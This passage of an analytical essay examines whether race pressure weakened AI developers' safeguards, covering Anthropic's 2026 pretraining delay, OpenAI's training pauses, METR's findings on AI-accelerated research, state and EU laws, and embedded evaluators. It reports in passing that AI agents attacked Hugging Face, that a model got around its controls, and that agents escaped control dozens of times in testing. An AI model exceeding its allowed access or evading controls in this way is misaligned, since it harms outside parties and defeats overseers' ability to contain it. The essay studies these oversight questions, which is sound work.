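Security improved the most, and a racing company would be expected to make some of those improvements to protect its lead. OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain this way, because better control of its agents also protects outsiders.

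Oversight gained the least. An engineer who moves from pretraining to security does more safety work but does not necessarily gain the right to object to a launch. OpenAI also lost potential objectors when it fired three safety researchers, according to Wall Street Journal coverage that thezvi cited in late October. Three dismissals do not establish a trend, but they ran counter to the other changes at OpenAI.

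### What the leaders said about acting alone

In his first essay, on 12 September, Amodei proposed slowing how fast models improve, in three stages. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* lists these as independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among developers in democratic countries, and eventually some coordination with China. Anthropic committed only to having the evaluators. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. President Trump rejected a slowdown, and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

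The prospectus was more guarded than the essay. In it, Anthropic told investors that the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic would not go beyond the evaluators unless the whole industry did. The six-week delay is at least a partial exception, since Anthropic did not make it conditional on anyone else taking a similar step.

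Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They write that OpenAI paused in September "at a real competitive cost" and that it increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that more cautious companies are not at a disadvantage. They propose limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and would let developers pass each successive capability level only after showing that their safeguards are good enough.

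On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed defining those levels by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It depends on the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that came next, and a lower score means better predictions. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's scores on a logarithmic scale as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began solving open problems in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the models typically gave the correct continuation a probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

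Pachocki expects further major abilities to appear at scores of about 0.70 to 0.68. He proposes that developers commit to common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not pass a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring what models do.

He acknowledged several weaknesses, including that developers use different test data and that a model that reasons at length becomes more capable with no change in perplexity. The second problem is serious. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

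Microsoft responded by publishing a score of 0.819 for one of its own models on OpenAI's data. It supported OpenAI's openness, but that support did not commit it to stopping at a given score. The Vanguard USA found no report of another developer agreeing to the limits.

Pachocki wrote that publishing the scores also gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. All of these leaders describe caution as a competitive disadvantage. They have a motive to do so, because this makes their own restraint look generous and supports rules that would bind their rivals. The trade-off they describe also appears in the models of racing.

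### How much a six-week delay costs

METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that the company's models were improving at about twice the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Part of the evidence came from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason.

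The estimate applies to well-specified tasks and is quite uncertain. Employees told METR that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average. This is far more than the measured acceleration, so their impressions are not a reliable measure of the company's pace.

At double the earlier pace, six weeks would bring as much progress as 12 weeks used to, or about eight to 18 weeks across METR's range. This supports Amodei's description of the delay as very substantial. But Anthropic postponed one stage of one model's development and continued other research, so it gave up only part of that progress. METR also finished collecting data before the end of October, so its figures cannot show whether the delay slowed the company.

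Acceleration also makes a fixed waiting period a weaker safeguard, because testers have the same number of days to understand a bigger change. METR found that Anthropic had completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October. If the company finished a frontier-advancing model every six weeks, the 14-day rule would keep the newest model out of capability research for a third of the time, and researchers could use its predecessor during the wait.

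In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thinks those models may already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. If METR is right, then during the months when Anthropic was strengthening its security, it was slow to recognise that this threshold applied.

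Competition also limited what METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made the work harder to check. His safety argument is reasonable, since revealing how to make faster progress could make the race more dangerous, but he also called the material commercially sensitive. OpenAI faced a similar choice over its perplexity scores and published them.

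### The rise in Anthropic's share price

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November to close at $106.45, the Associated Press reports. One day's trading doesn't show whether investors saw the delay as harmless or welcome. The prospectus had disclosed a delay a month earlier, before the shares were on the market, so investors already knew the main fact.

Tech Trenches notes that MSCI, which compiles share indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, which forces index funds to buy. Amodei also wrote in his essay that Claude had helped Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell, according to Mynavi News. Investors may have been buying Anthropic because its product looked more capable. The price had also been swinging widely, from a valuation of $2 trillion on 19 November, the first day of trading,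 to around $1.3 trillion by the end of the month.

### Evidence that race pressure is weaker than claimed

OpenAI and Anthropic strengthened safeguards while several rivals were close behind, although no binding rule required it. They gave up things that racing companies value, including training time, a flagship launch and experienced engineers. Race pressure therefore does not always stop companies from strengthening safeguards.

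The six-week delay is better evidence than the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview earlier in the year. A company that holds back a finished model can still use it internally, but one that postpones pretraining has to wait longer for its next model. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by restricting Mythos. If so, it accepted another delay when its smaller lead made waiting a greater competitive risk.

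Companies further behind also took precautions. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases up to mid-September, only 3.6% of which had published safety reports. She argues that Chinese companies have since become more serious. Tencent published an 81-page system card with independent tests. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, which probably made the product less useful to some customers. These developers had more reason than the leaders to put speed first. However, Thorbecke points to pressure from the Chinese government, which was planning AI legislation, so their behaviour is not clear evidence of what companies do without government pressure.

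### Evidence that the recovery depended on unusual conditions

The early measures came after public accidents. OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face and again after a model got around its controls, and Anthropic's August measures followed its own breaches. Only the November delay was not prompted by a particular incident, by Amodei's account, and Anthropic decided on it after a summer of break-ins had drawn in regulators, customers and the public. Accidents increase the harm companies expect from weak safeguards, so they may spend more on safeguards even if race pressure is as strong as ever.

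Race pressure may also have fallen, because a company that delays loses less ground if its closest rival is delaying too. OpenAI had already paused twice and cancelled a launch when Anthropic disclosed that it was postponing pretraining. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that OpenAI's safety problems had slowed it about as much as the delay slowed Anthropic. If so, these months are partly a test of how companies behave when their main competitor has slowed down. Their behavior would fit Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which one firm's restraint can make restraint worthwhile for the other.

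Most customers would have noticed little. Both companies released new models in November, and Anthropic listed its shares in between. Anthropic's measures are also easy to reverse, because the company itself decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining, which research counts as safety work during the 14 days, and whether the experiment continues. It has incentives to end the wait. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if it fails.

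Outsiders cannot easily confirm that the delay happened. Another commenter asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the time refining them, as it would have done anyway. This is possible, since METR found three recent unreleased models. But a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, and for this reason even Tech Trenches, which is otherwise dismissive, accepts that Anthropic did delay something. There is more doubt about how much the delay set Anthropic back than about whether it happened.

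The evidence rules out the strongest form of the claim, that competition prevents any safeguard from recovering, but it is consistent with a weaker form, that competition weakens safeguards until an accident interrupts the decline. A better test would be whether the measures last through a few months without accidents while a rival is gaining ground. By early December, neither company had been in that situation.

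### A shared driver

In the same autumn, security, the hold on releases, the time for evaluation and the number of people working on safety all increased at Anthropic. This is co-movement, though towards stronger safeguards. If a separate group had controlled each safeguard, the improvements would more likely have come at different times, as each group found faults in its own work.

The kind of decision is stronger evidence than the timing, because a frightening accident could alarm several independent teams at once. A head of security might tighten access to a cluster without asking anyone, but no head of security or testing could normally move over 100 engineers between departments, postpone the company's next model and keep a product off the market. Top management makes those decisions, and the chief executive announced them. Staff may have influenced him, though they still needed his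 agreement. Thorbecke mentions reports that employees at both companies feared that unreleased models were becoming too powerful to launch safely.

The pattern is less complete at OpenAI because of the dismissals, but the training pauses and the cancelled launch also required authority over several safeguards at once. A management team with that authority can weaken the safeguards together as well as strengthen them, so the recovery is evidence against treating them as independent.

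The shared cause also limits how much protection the recovery provides. Suppose the failure probability of each of four safeguards falls from 0.1 to 0.05. If the safeguards failed independently, the probability that all four fail would drop 16-fold. With a beta factor of 0.1, it would only halve, from about 0.010 to 0.005, because the shared cause still accounts for nearly all of the remaining risk.

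## Laws and outside testers as separately governed safeguards

A safeguard outside the chief executive's control could survive a decision that weakens all the others. This is the best argument for treating safeguards as independent, and it holds even if the outside safeguard isn't very good. In the earlier example of a changing race, a fifth internal safeguard that failed 10% of the time on average only halved the risk, because it was under the same pressure as the others. An outside safeguard that failed 50% of the time, whatever rivals were doing, would also halve it. A mediocre regulator can therefore reduce risk as much as a good internal team, as long as rivals' launches don't affect its work.

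### Four tests of separate governance

Four questions help establish whether a safeguard really has separate governance:

- Budget: does someone other than the developer decide how much money, staff and computing power it gets?
- Timing: does someone else decide when the work starts and how long it lasts?
- Information: can the people doing the work see what they need without the developer's permission?
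- Stopping power: can they prevent or reverse a release?

Several safeguards in the earlier cases failed at least one of these tests. For example, OpenAI's managers controlled both the Superalignment team's chips and the launch date that left GPT-4o's testers short of time, and the company's Safety Advisory Group could not impose a delay.

It also matters who writes the standard. A fixed standard, such as a legal limit on a pollutant, stays the same when a company finds it inconvenient, but a company that only has to publish and follow its own safety framework can lower its release thresholds before releasing a model. OpenAI revised its framework the day before it released o3, and Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4.

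### The European Union's duties for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act comes closest to passing the four tests. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default means any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, test them against attacks, reduce the risks they find, maintain cybersecurity and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

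The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU pays the Commission's staff, who can open an inquiry whenever they choose. But developers do not need the Commission's approval before a launch, so a company in a hurry can release a model first and dispute any objections later. Recalling a model achieves little once people have downloaded its weights. The powers are four months old, and the Commission does not seem to have used them to restrict a model yet.

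The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. Most leading developers, though not Meta, have signed at least the safety chapter of a code of practice that explains how to comply. Under the code, each developer writes its own framework, including its criteria for acceptable risk, and sends it to the Commission, an outside authority that can reject the criteria as inadequate.

The Act also exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. This exemption probably covers much of what happened at OpenAI in July 2026, since the company never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Such gaps make a reliable safeguard less useful. An independent check that works 90% of the time cuts the risk to 10% of its former level if it covers every route to harm, but only to 55% if it covers half of them.

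The duties may also reduce race pressure itself. Felstead (2025) notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Article 55 raises the minimum for every developer in a coordinated way.

### California's and New York's laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to write, publish and implement a safety framework, according to the official summary on CalMatters. It also requires them to report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. In *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, says of the companies' frameworks, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A developer that changes its framework must publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days, but it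 doesn't need anyone's consent. Almost two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause.

The Midas Project alleges that OpenAI has broken even the rules it chose. In May 2026 OpenAI published the framework that the law requires, which is separate from its Preparedness Framework. In the legally required framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. Forlini reports that OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them. The company says it is confident that it complied and that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work. The Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger behind the summer's breaches.

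Anyone can check that the tiers are missing, but a court would have to decide whether their absence is illegal. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or $3 million if all three allegations succeed. That probably wouldn't change a launch date at a company of OpenAI's size.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the Hugging Face attack did not trigger SB 53's disclosure rules. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation.

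California sued OpenAI over the attack on 16 November. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. These laws apply to businesses generally, and OpenAI cannot revise them. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, the state wants a court to order secure test environments and better monitoring, and is seeking $2,500 per violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky.

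The suit could therefore give an outsider real power over how OpenAI tests its models, though only after an accident and probably after years in court. It also shows the limits of a legal right to information. The California Attorney General says that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material and redacted messages, although it admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. In the complaint, the state blames a culture that it alleges puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the state, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major developer has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

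New York cannot enforce the main duties in its RAISE Act until the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will then have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and a new state office will assess the developers. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 also contained something close to a fixed standard, a ban on releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's SB 53.

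### Government and contracted testers

The British government founded and funds the UK AI Security Institute, so developers do not control its budget. But no British law requires developers to give the institute their models, so they decide whether and when to do so. Google gave it Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing the model. The institute can publish what it finds or warn ministers, but it cannot stop a launch.

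Private evaluators depend even more on the developer. METR, for example, had 15 days to test o3. Contracts can also bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Developers also choose their evaluators, so an evaluator that embarrasses a client may not get another contract, even if nobody threatens it.

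To avoid the pressure of launch dates, METR designed the exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* to be repeated periodically, whether or not a release was near. Developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. The periodic schedule takes some control over timing away from developers, but they still had to volunteer, and they approved which non-public information METR could disclose.

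### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who arrive just before a release also miss dangers that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack. In September 2026, Amodei and Altman promised to give evaluators access comparable to an employee's. At Anthropic, evaluators would observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and uses its models.

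Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and will pay for the work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators had argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would make their funding more independent of the company.

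OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November. Their tasks differ considerably:

- Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to subvert the controls on them.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and will set its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's tests of alignment.
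- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will work mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The assessors have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI responded that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

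Some of the terms do protect the evaluators. Apollo may publish unfavourable findings. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo may publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the choice of assessors is good and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to do this, but he thinks the arrangement does not fulfil Altman's promise.

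The assessors will produce reports, which OpenAI's managers can act on or ignore. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions. A published report can still affect what customers, courts and regulators do, but this takes longer than a launch.

Competition also affects how much outsiders can see. People familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators might take secrets to rivals. The proposed precautions included having company employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both companies had publicly endorsed editorial independence, but according to these people, on 5 October they were still seeking strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's position seemed to have softened.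 It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve full reports.

This is unusually direct evidence that race pressure affects an outside safeguard. The pressure works differently here than in a hurried launch, because a company worried about its secrets would restrict access even if it had plenty of time. As with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's report, some protection is reasonable, but evaluators often need to know how a company trains its models to judge the risk.

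Outside testing can also depend on a company's own oversight staff. Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, and disputed Balesni's claim that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If employees become afraid to speak, outside testing and internal oversight weaken together, because evaluators learn less and the company hears fewer objections.

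The table applies the four tests to these arrangements. For the laws, it applies them to the authorities that enforce the laws, because developers still carry out and pay for most of the testing. Arrangements marked "Partly" vary widely in how far they meet a test.

| Arrangement | Separate budget | Separate timing | Access to information without permission | Power to stop a release | Use by early December 2026 |
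|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes, after launch | Enforcement powers since August; no known restriction |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | In force since January; alleged breaches |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | No | No | No | Regular tests |
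| Contracted evaluators | Partly | Rarely | No | No | Regular tests |
| Embedded evaluators | Partly | Partly | No | No | First pilots agreed |

### Competition between nations

A regulator has no product to launch, so it doesn't lose customers when a company releases a new model. But it answers to politicians, who may worry about other countries getting ahead. Competition can therefore weaken laws too, though more slowly than it weakens companies' own safeguards.

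The EU's postponement of its "high-risk" duties looks like an example. These duties cover AI used in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and medical devices, and are separate from those on general-purpose models. Most were due to start in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. An amending law moved the dates to December 2027 and August 2028. When the Commission proposed the change in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies needed were late and that many member states had not yet appointed the necessary authorities. It also presented the change as part of a wider effort to make European business more competitive.

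Late standards would have been a problem even without a race, so competition was at most one cause of the postponement. The EU also let the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which matter most for frontier developers, begin on schedule. The postponement is therefore weak evidence that international competition has eroded these safeguards.

American federal policy is better evidence. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of broadband funding. The order cited the burden of 50 different sets of rules and the race with foreign adversaries. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but it can make such laws more expensive for states to pass.

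In September 2026, Trump also rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown. At the end of that month, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Signatories agree to internal controls, a board committee and an independent external auditor or evaluator. CNBC reports that Trump praised the executives for "tremendous self-policing". Because the accord is voluntary, auditors have to negotiate the budget, timing and scope of audits with the companies they audit.

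The accord may still have had some effect, since ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI says its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord. But the same statement suggested to Mowshowitz that OpenAI was retreating from Altman's stronger promise of employee-level access, because it cited the accord without mentioning that promise. Federal policy is not entirely hands-off either, because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law, has opened an investigation of the whole industry.

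On 9 September, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent AI auditors. Auditors must register from 2029, and they may not audit a company if a financial or business interest would be expected to impair their objectivity. Accenture's partnership with Anthropic would at least raise the question of whether it could audit Anthropic. The laws do not require developers to have an audit, but having one can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. On 18 September, Newsom ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing state-approved auditors inside frontier companies. If California placed auditors there, developers would no longer have sole control over who examines them.

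California has a financial reason not to slow the AI industry down. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), AI companies in the state attracted $366 billion of venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and this helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. The state sued OpenAI anyway. This safeguard was separately governed partly because the attorney general is elected separately and doesn't write the state's budget.

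Federal resistance and economic interest have not stopped the states from passing laws, but may have influenced what the laws contain. New York dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases, and California's audits are optional. Newsom also vetoed a stronger bill in 2024 because, he said, it applied strict standards based on a model's size, whether or not people used the model in risky settings. He might have vetoed it, and Hochul might have made her changes to New York's bill, even without a race.

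When political pressure weakens a law, the weakness is roughly constant, so it need not coincide with the periods when everyone inside the company is in a hurry. Internal testing can weaken during those periods, for example when a testing team gives up a week because a rival is about to launch. Even a weak law can therefore reduce the risk at those times, unless it has no means of preventing the harm.

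### Whether large developers want rules that burden their rivals

Developers' support for regulation can be part of the competition. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun, director of Open Markets Institute Europe, warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel". Calls for a slowdown have come as cheaper Chinese models with published weights catch up with closed American ones, and Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds the timing "very suspicious". Both accept that the companies' safety concerns are at least partly genuine.

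OpenAI reportedly supports tighter limits on China's access to advanced chips, which would directly burden OpenAI's rivals and hardly affect its own safeguards. By contrast, its proposed amendment to SB 53 would burden OpenAI itself by requiring it to monitor models in training. But the company wanted this duty to cover only conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, and it may have expected California to act after the attack anyway.

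OpenAI also supported the two auditing laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it said they would create conflicting standards, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Supporting optional audits commits a developer to little. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules at the same time, which would constrain it more, though it might benefit if they replaced stricter state laws.

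A developer that sincerely wanted to be careful would want its rivals to follow the same rules, because it would then lose less by waiting. Wanting to bind competitors is therefore poor evidence of bad faith. Private agreements are harder to arrange than laws because, as Felstead explains, a pact between developers to pause or limit their output could violate American antitrust law. Fear of prosecution may discourage such pacts even if a court would have allowed them. A law that imposed the same pause on every developer would avoid this problem, and developers would not control its timing.

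## What the cases share and where they differ

Five developers appear repeatedly in the record from 2024 to late 2026, and a single table makes it possible to count how often their safeguards weakened together. Each cell gives the direction in which a safeguard changed and a grade for the evidence:

- A: a published document, or an action the company has acknowledged
- B: a statement by the company or a named person that outsiders cannot fully check
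- C: anonymous sources, or an outside reviewer's opinion

A cell says "unknown" if no source adequately compares the safeguard with its earlier state.

| Company and period | Evaluation | Security | Release thresholds | Oversight staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2024 (GPT-4o) | Weakened (B) | Unknown | Unchanged (A) | Weakened (A) |
| OpenAI, April 2025 (o3) | Weakened (C) | Strengthened (C) | Weakened (A) | Strengthened (A) |
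| Google, March 2025 to July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened (C) | Unknown |
| Meta, 2025 to July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weakened (C) | Unknown |
| xAI, July 2025 to April 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Strengthened (A) | Weakened (C) |
| Anthropic, March to May 2025 | Unknown | Strengthened (B) | Weakened (A) | Unknown |
| Anthropic, February 2026 (end of the pledge to pause) | Unknown | Unchanged (A) | Weakened (A) | Unknown |
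| Anthropic, April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | Unknown | Unknown | Strengthened (A) | Unknown |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, test breaches of 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI, August to November 2026 | Unknown | Strengthened (B) | Strengthened (A) | Weakened (A) |
| Anthropic, August to November 2026 | Strengthened (B) | Strengthened (B) | Strengthened (B) | Unknown |

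Several entries are debatable. Google and xAI published safety reports late, but a late report is not evidence of less testing, so their evaluations are marked as unknown. The test breaches are not marked as stronger or weaker, because an accident does not show that a safeguard was stronger before. Withholding a model counts as a stronger threshold if the developer's main safety framework did not clearly require it, as with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-6.1 Astra. xAI strengthened its thresholds only in its written policy.

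Anthropic both added and dropped safety commitments in spring 2025. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a new threshold, under which the company would add security before releasing a model that could help a moderately resourced state program develop chemical or biological weapons. But Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level in advance, and *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that the company's policy still lacked detailed tests for the next level when it released Claude Opus 4. The table lists the dropped commitment as a weakening because it was about to apply.

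Staff departures are the hardest to classify. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* in mid-February that safety researchers had publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within a single week. Anthropic's cell for that month stays unknown because there is no count of the people who replaced them. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 counts as weakening, but the company and two of the researchers disagree about the reasons, so a sceptic could reasonably change that cell to unknown.

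### What the table says about the claim

Half of the 44 cells are unknown. The rest contain ten weakenings, ten strengthenings and two safeguards that did not change.

No row shows all four safeguards weakening. In eight rows, at least one safeguard held or grew stronger. The rows for Google, Meta and the test breaches have too many unknown cells to tell whether all four weakened. Two safeguards weakened at OpenAI in both 2024 and 2025, and only one weakened in each of six other rows. In four rows, some safeguards weakened while others grew stronger.

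Of the four safeguards, evaluation, release thresholds and oversight staff have each weakened in at least one case. Security has not, as far as public evidence shows. Thresholds weakened most often, in five rows, but they are the easiest to observe because companies publish their frameworks. The direction of change is known in ten rows for thresholds, compared with three for evaluation.

There is less evidence about timing than the number of weakenings suggests. Only the two early OpenAI rows show more than one safeguard weakening at the same company in the same period. The clearest case of safeguards changing together is Anthropic in late 2026, when three grew stronger.

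Competition is the stated reason even less often. A company document and a named executive both cited competitors for only one of the ten weakenings, Anthropic's withdrawal of its pledge to pause. The link is weaker in OpenAI's 2025 framework, which makes a rival's conduct a condition for loosening OpenAI's requirements later. Anonymous insiders blamed competition for the two cuts in OpenAI's testing. No company or named insider has blamed it for a loss of oversight staff. Competition was also a reported reason for one of the improvements, OpenAI's tighter security after DeepSeek released a rival model.

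People at the companies speak more freely about the pressure in general. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in July 2026 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a petition acknowledging that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood quotes, Amodei predicted that the race would make it "increasingly hard to focus on addressing autonomy risks", the dangers of AI acting on its own. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who takes the stakes seriously.

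These statements are good evidence that people inside the companies feel race pressure, but none of them connects that pressure to a particular shortened test or loosened rule. Many of the speakers were also arguing for limits that would bind their rivals as well. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns that evidence for one step in an argument about catastrophe does not automatically support the rest. Likewise, the pressure could be real and a given safeguard could still have weakened for another reason.

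### How well the allocation model predicted the exceptions

The allocation model, in which a developer divides a fixed number of staff-weeks, predicted that security against theft would hold up because a developer could lose its lead to theft. Of the predictions, this one fits the cases best. Security grew stronger in four of the five rows where its direction is known, and did not change in the fifth. Some of the measures show the predicted motive. Mathur reports that Anthropic plans to move more of its research into restricted computing environments to protect its algorithmic secrets. However, two of the four improvements came after the breaches of summer 2026, and a company frightened by an accident would have made them even if it had no lead to protect.

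The model also predicted that evaluation, thresholds and oversight staff would weaken together before a rival's launch. In May 2024 OpenAI's evaluations and oversight weakened, but its written thresholds did not change. In April 2025 its evaluations and thresholds weakened, while employees gained formal rights to report violations. Those rights take almost no staff time until someone uses them, so they could be consistent with the model, but the prediction held for at most two of the three safeguards in either period.

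It is too early to test the prediction that developers will keep the safeguards fixed by law while cutting back on whatever the law leaves out. One possible sign of this is that Anthropic, like OpenAI, wrote a separate compliance framework for California's SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. thezvi takes this as proof that Anthropic will prepare one document for the law and another "for real". A less suspicious reading is that lawyers want a legally binding text to promise as little as possible.

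The model did not predict the recovery of late 2026, when rivals were still close. The model can fit the recovery afterwards if we assume that the accidents made developers give more weight to every safeguard. But almost any outcome fits if those weights can be changed after the fact, so this explanation is not evidence for the model.

### Other explanations for safeguards moving together

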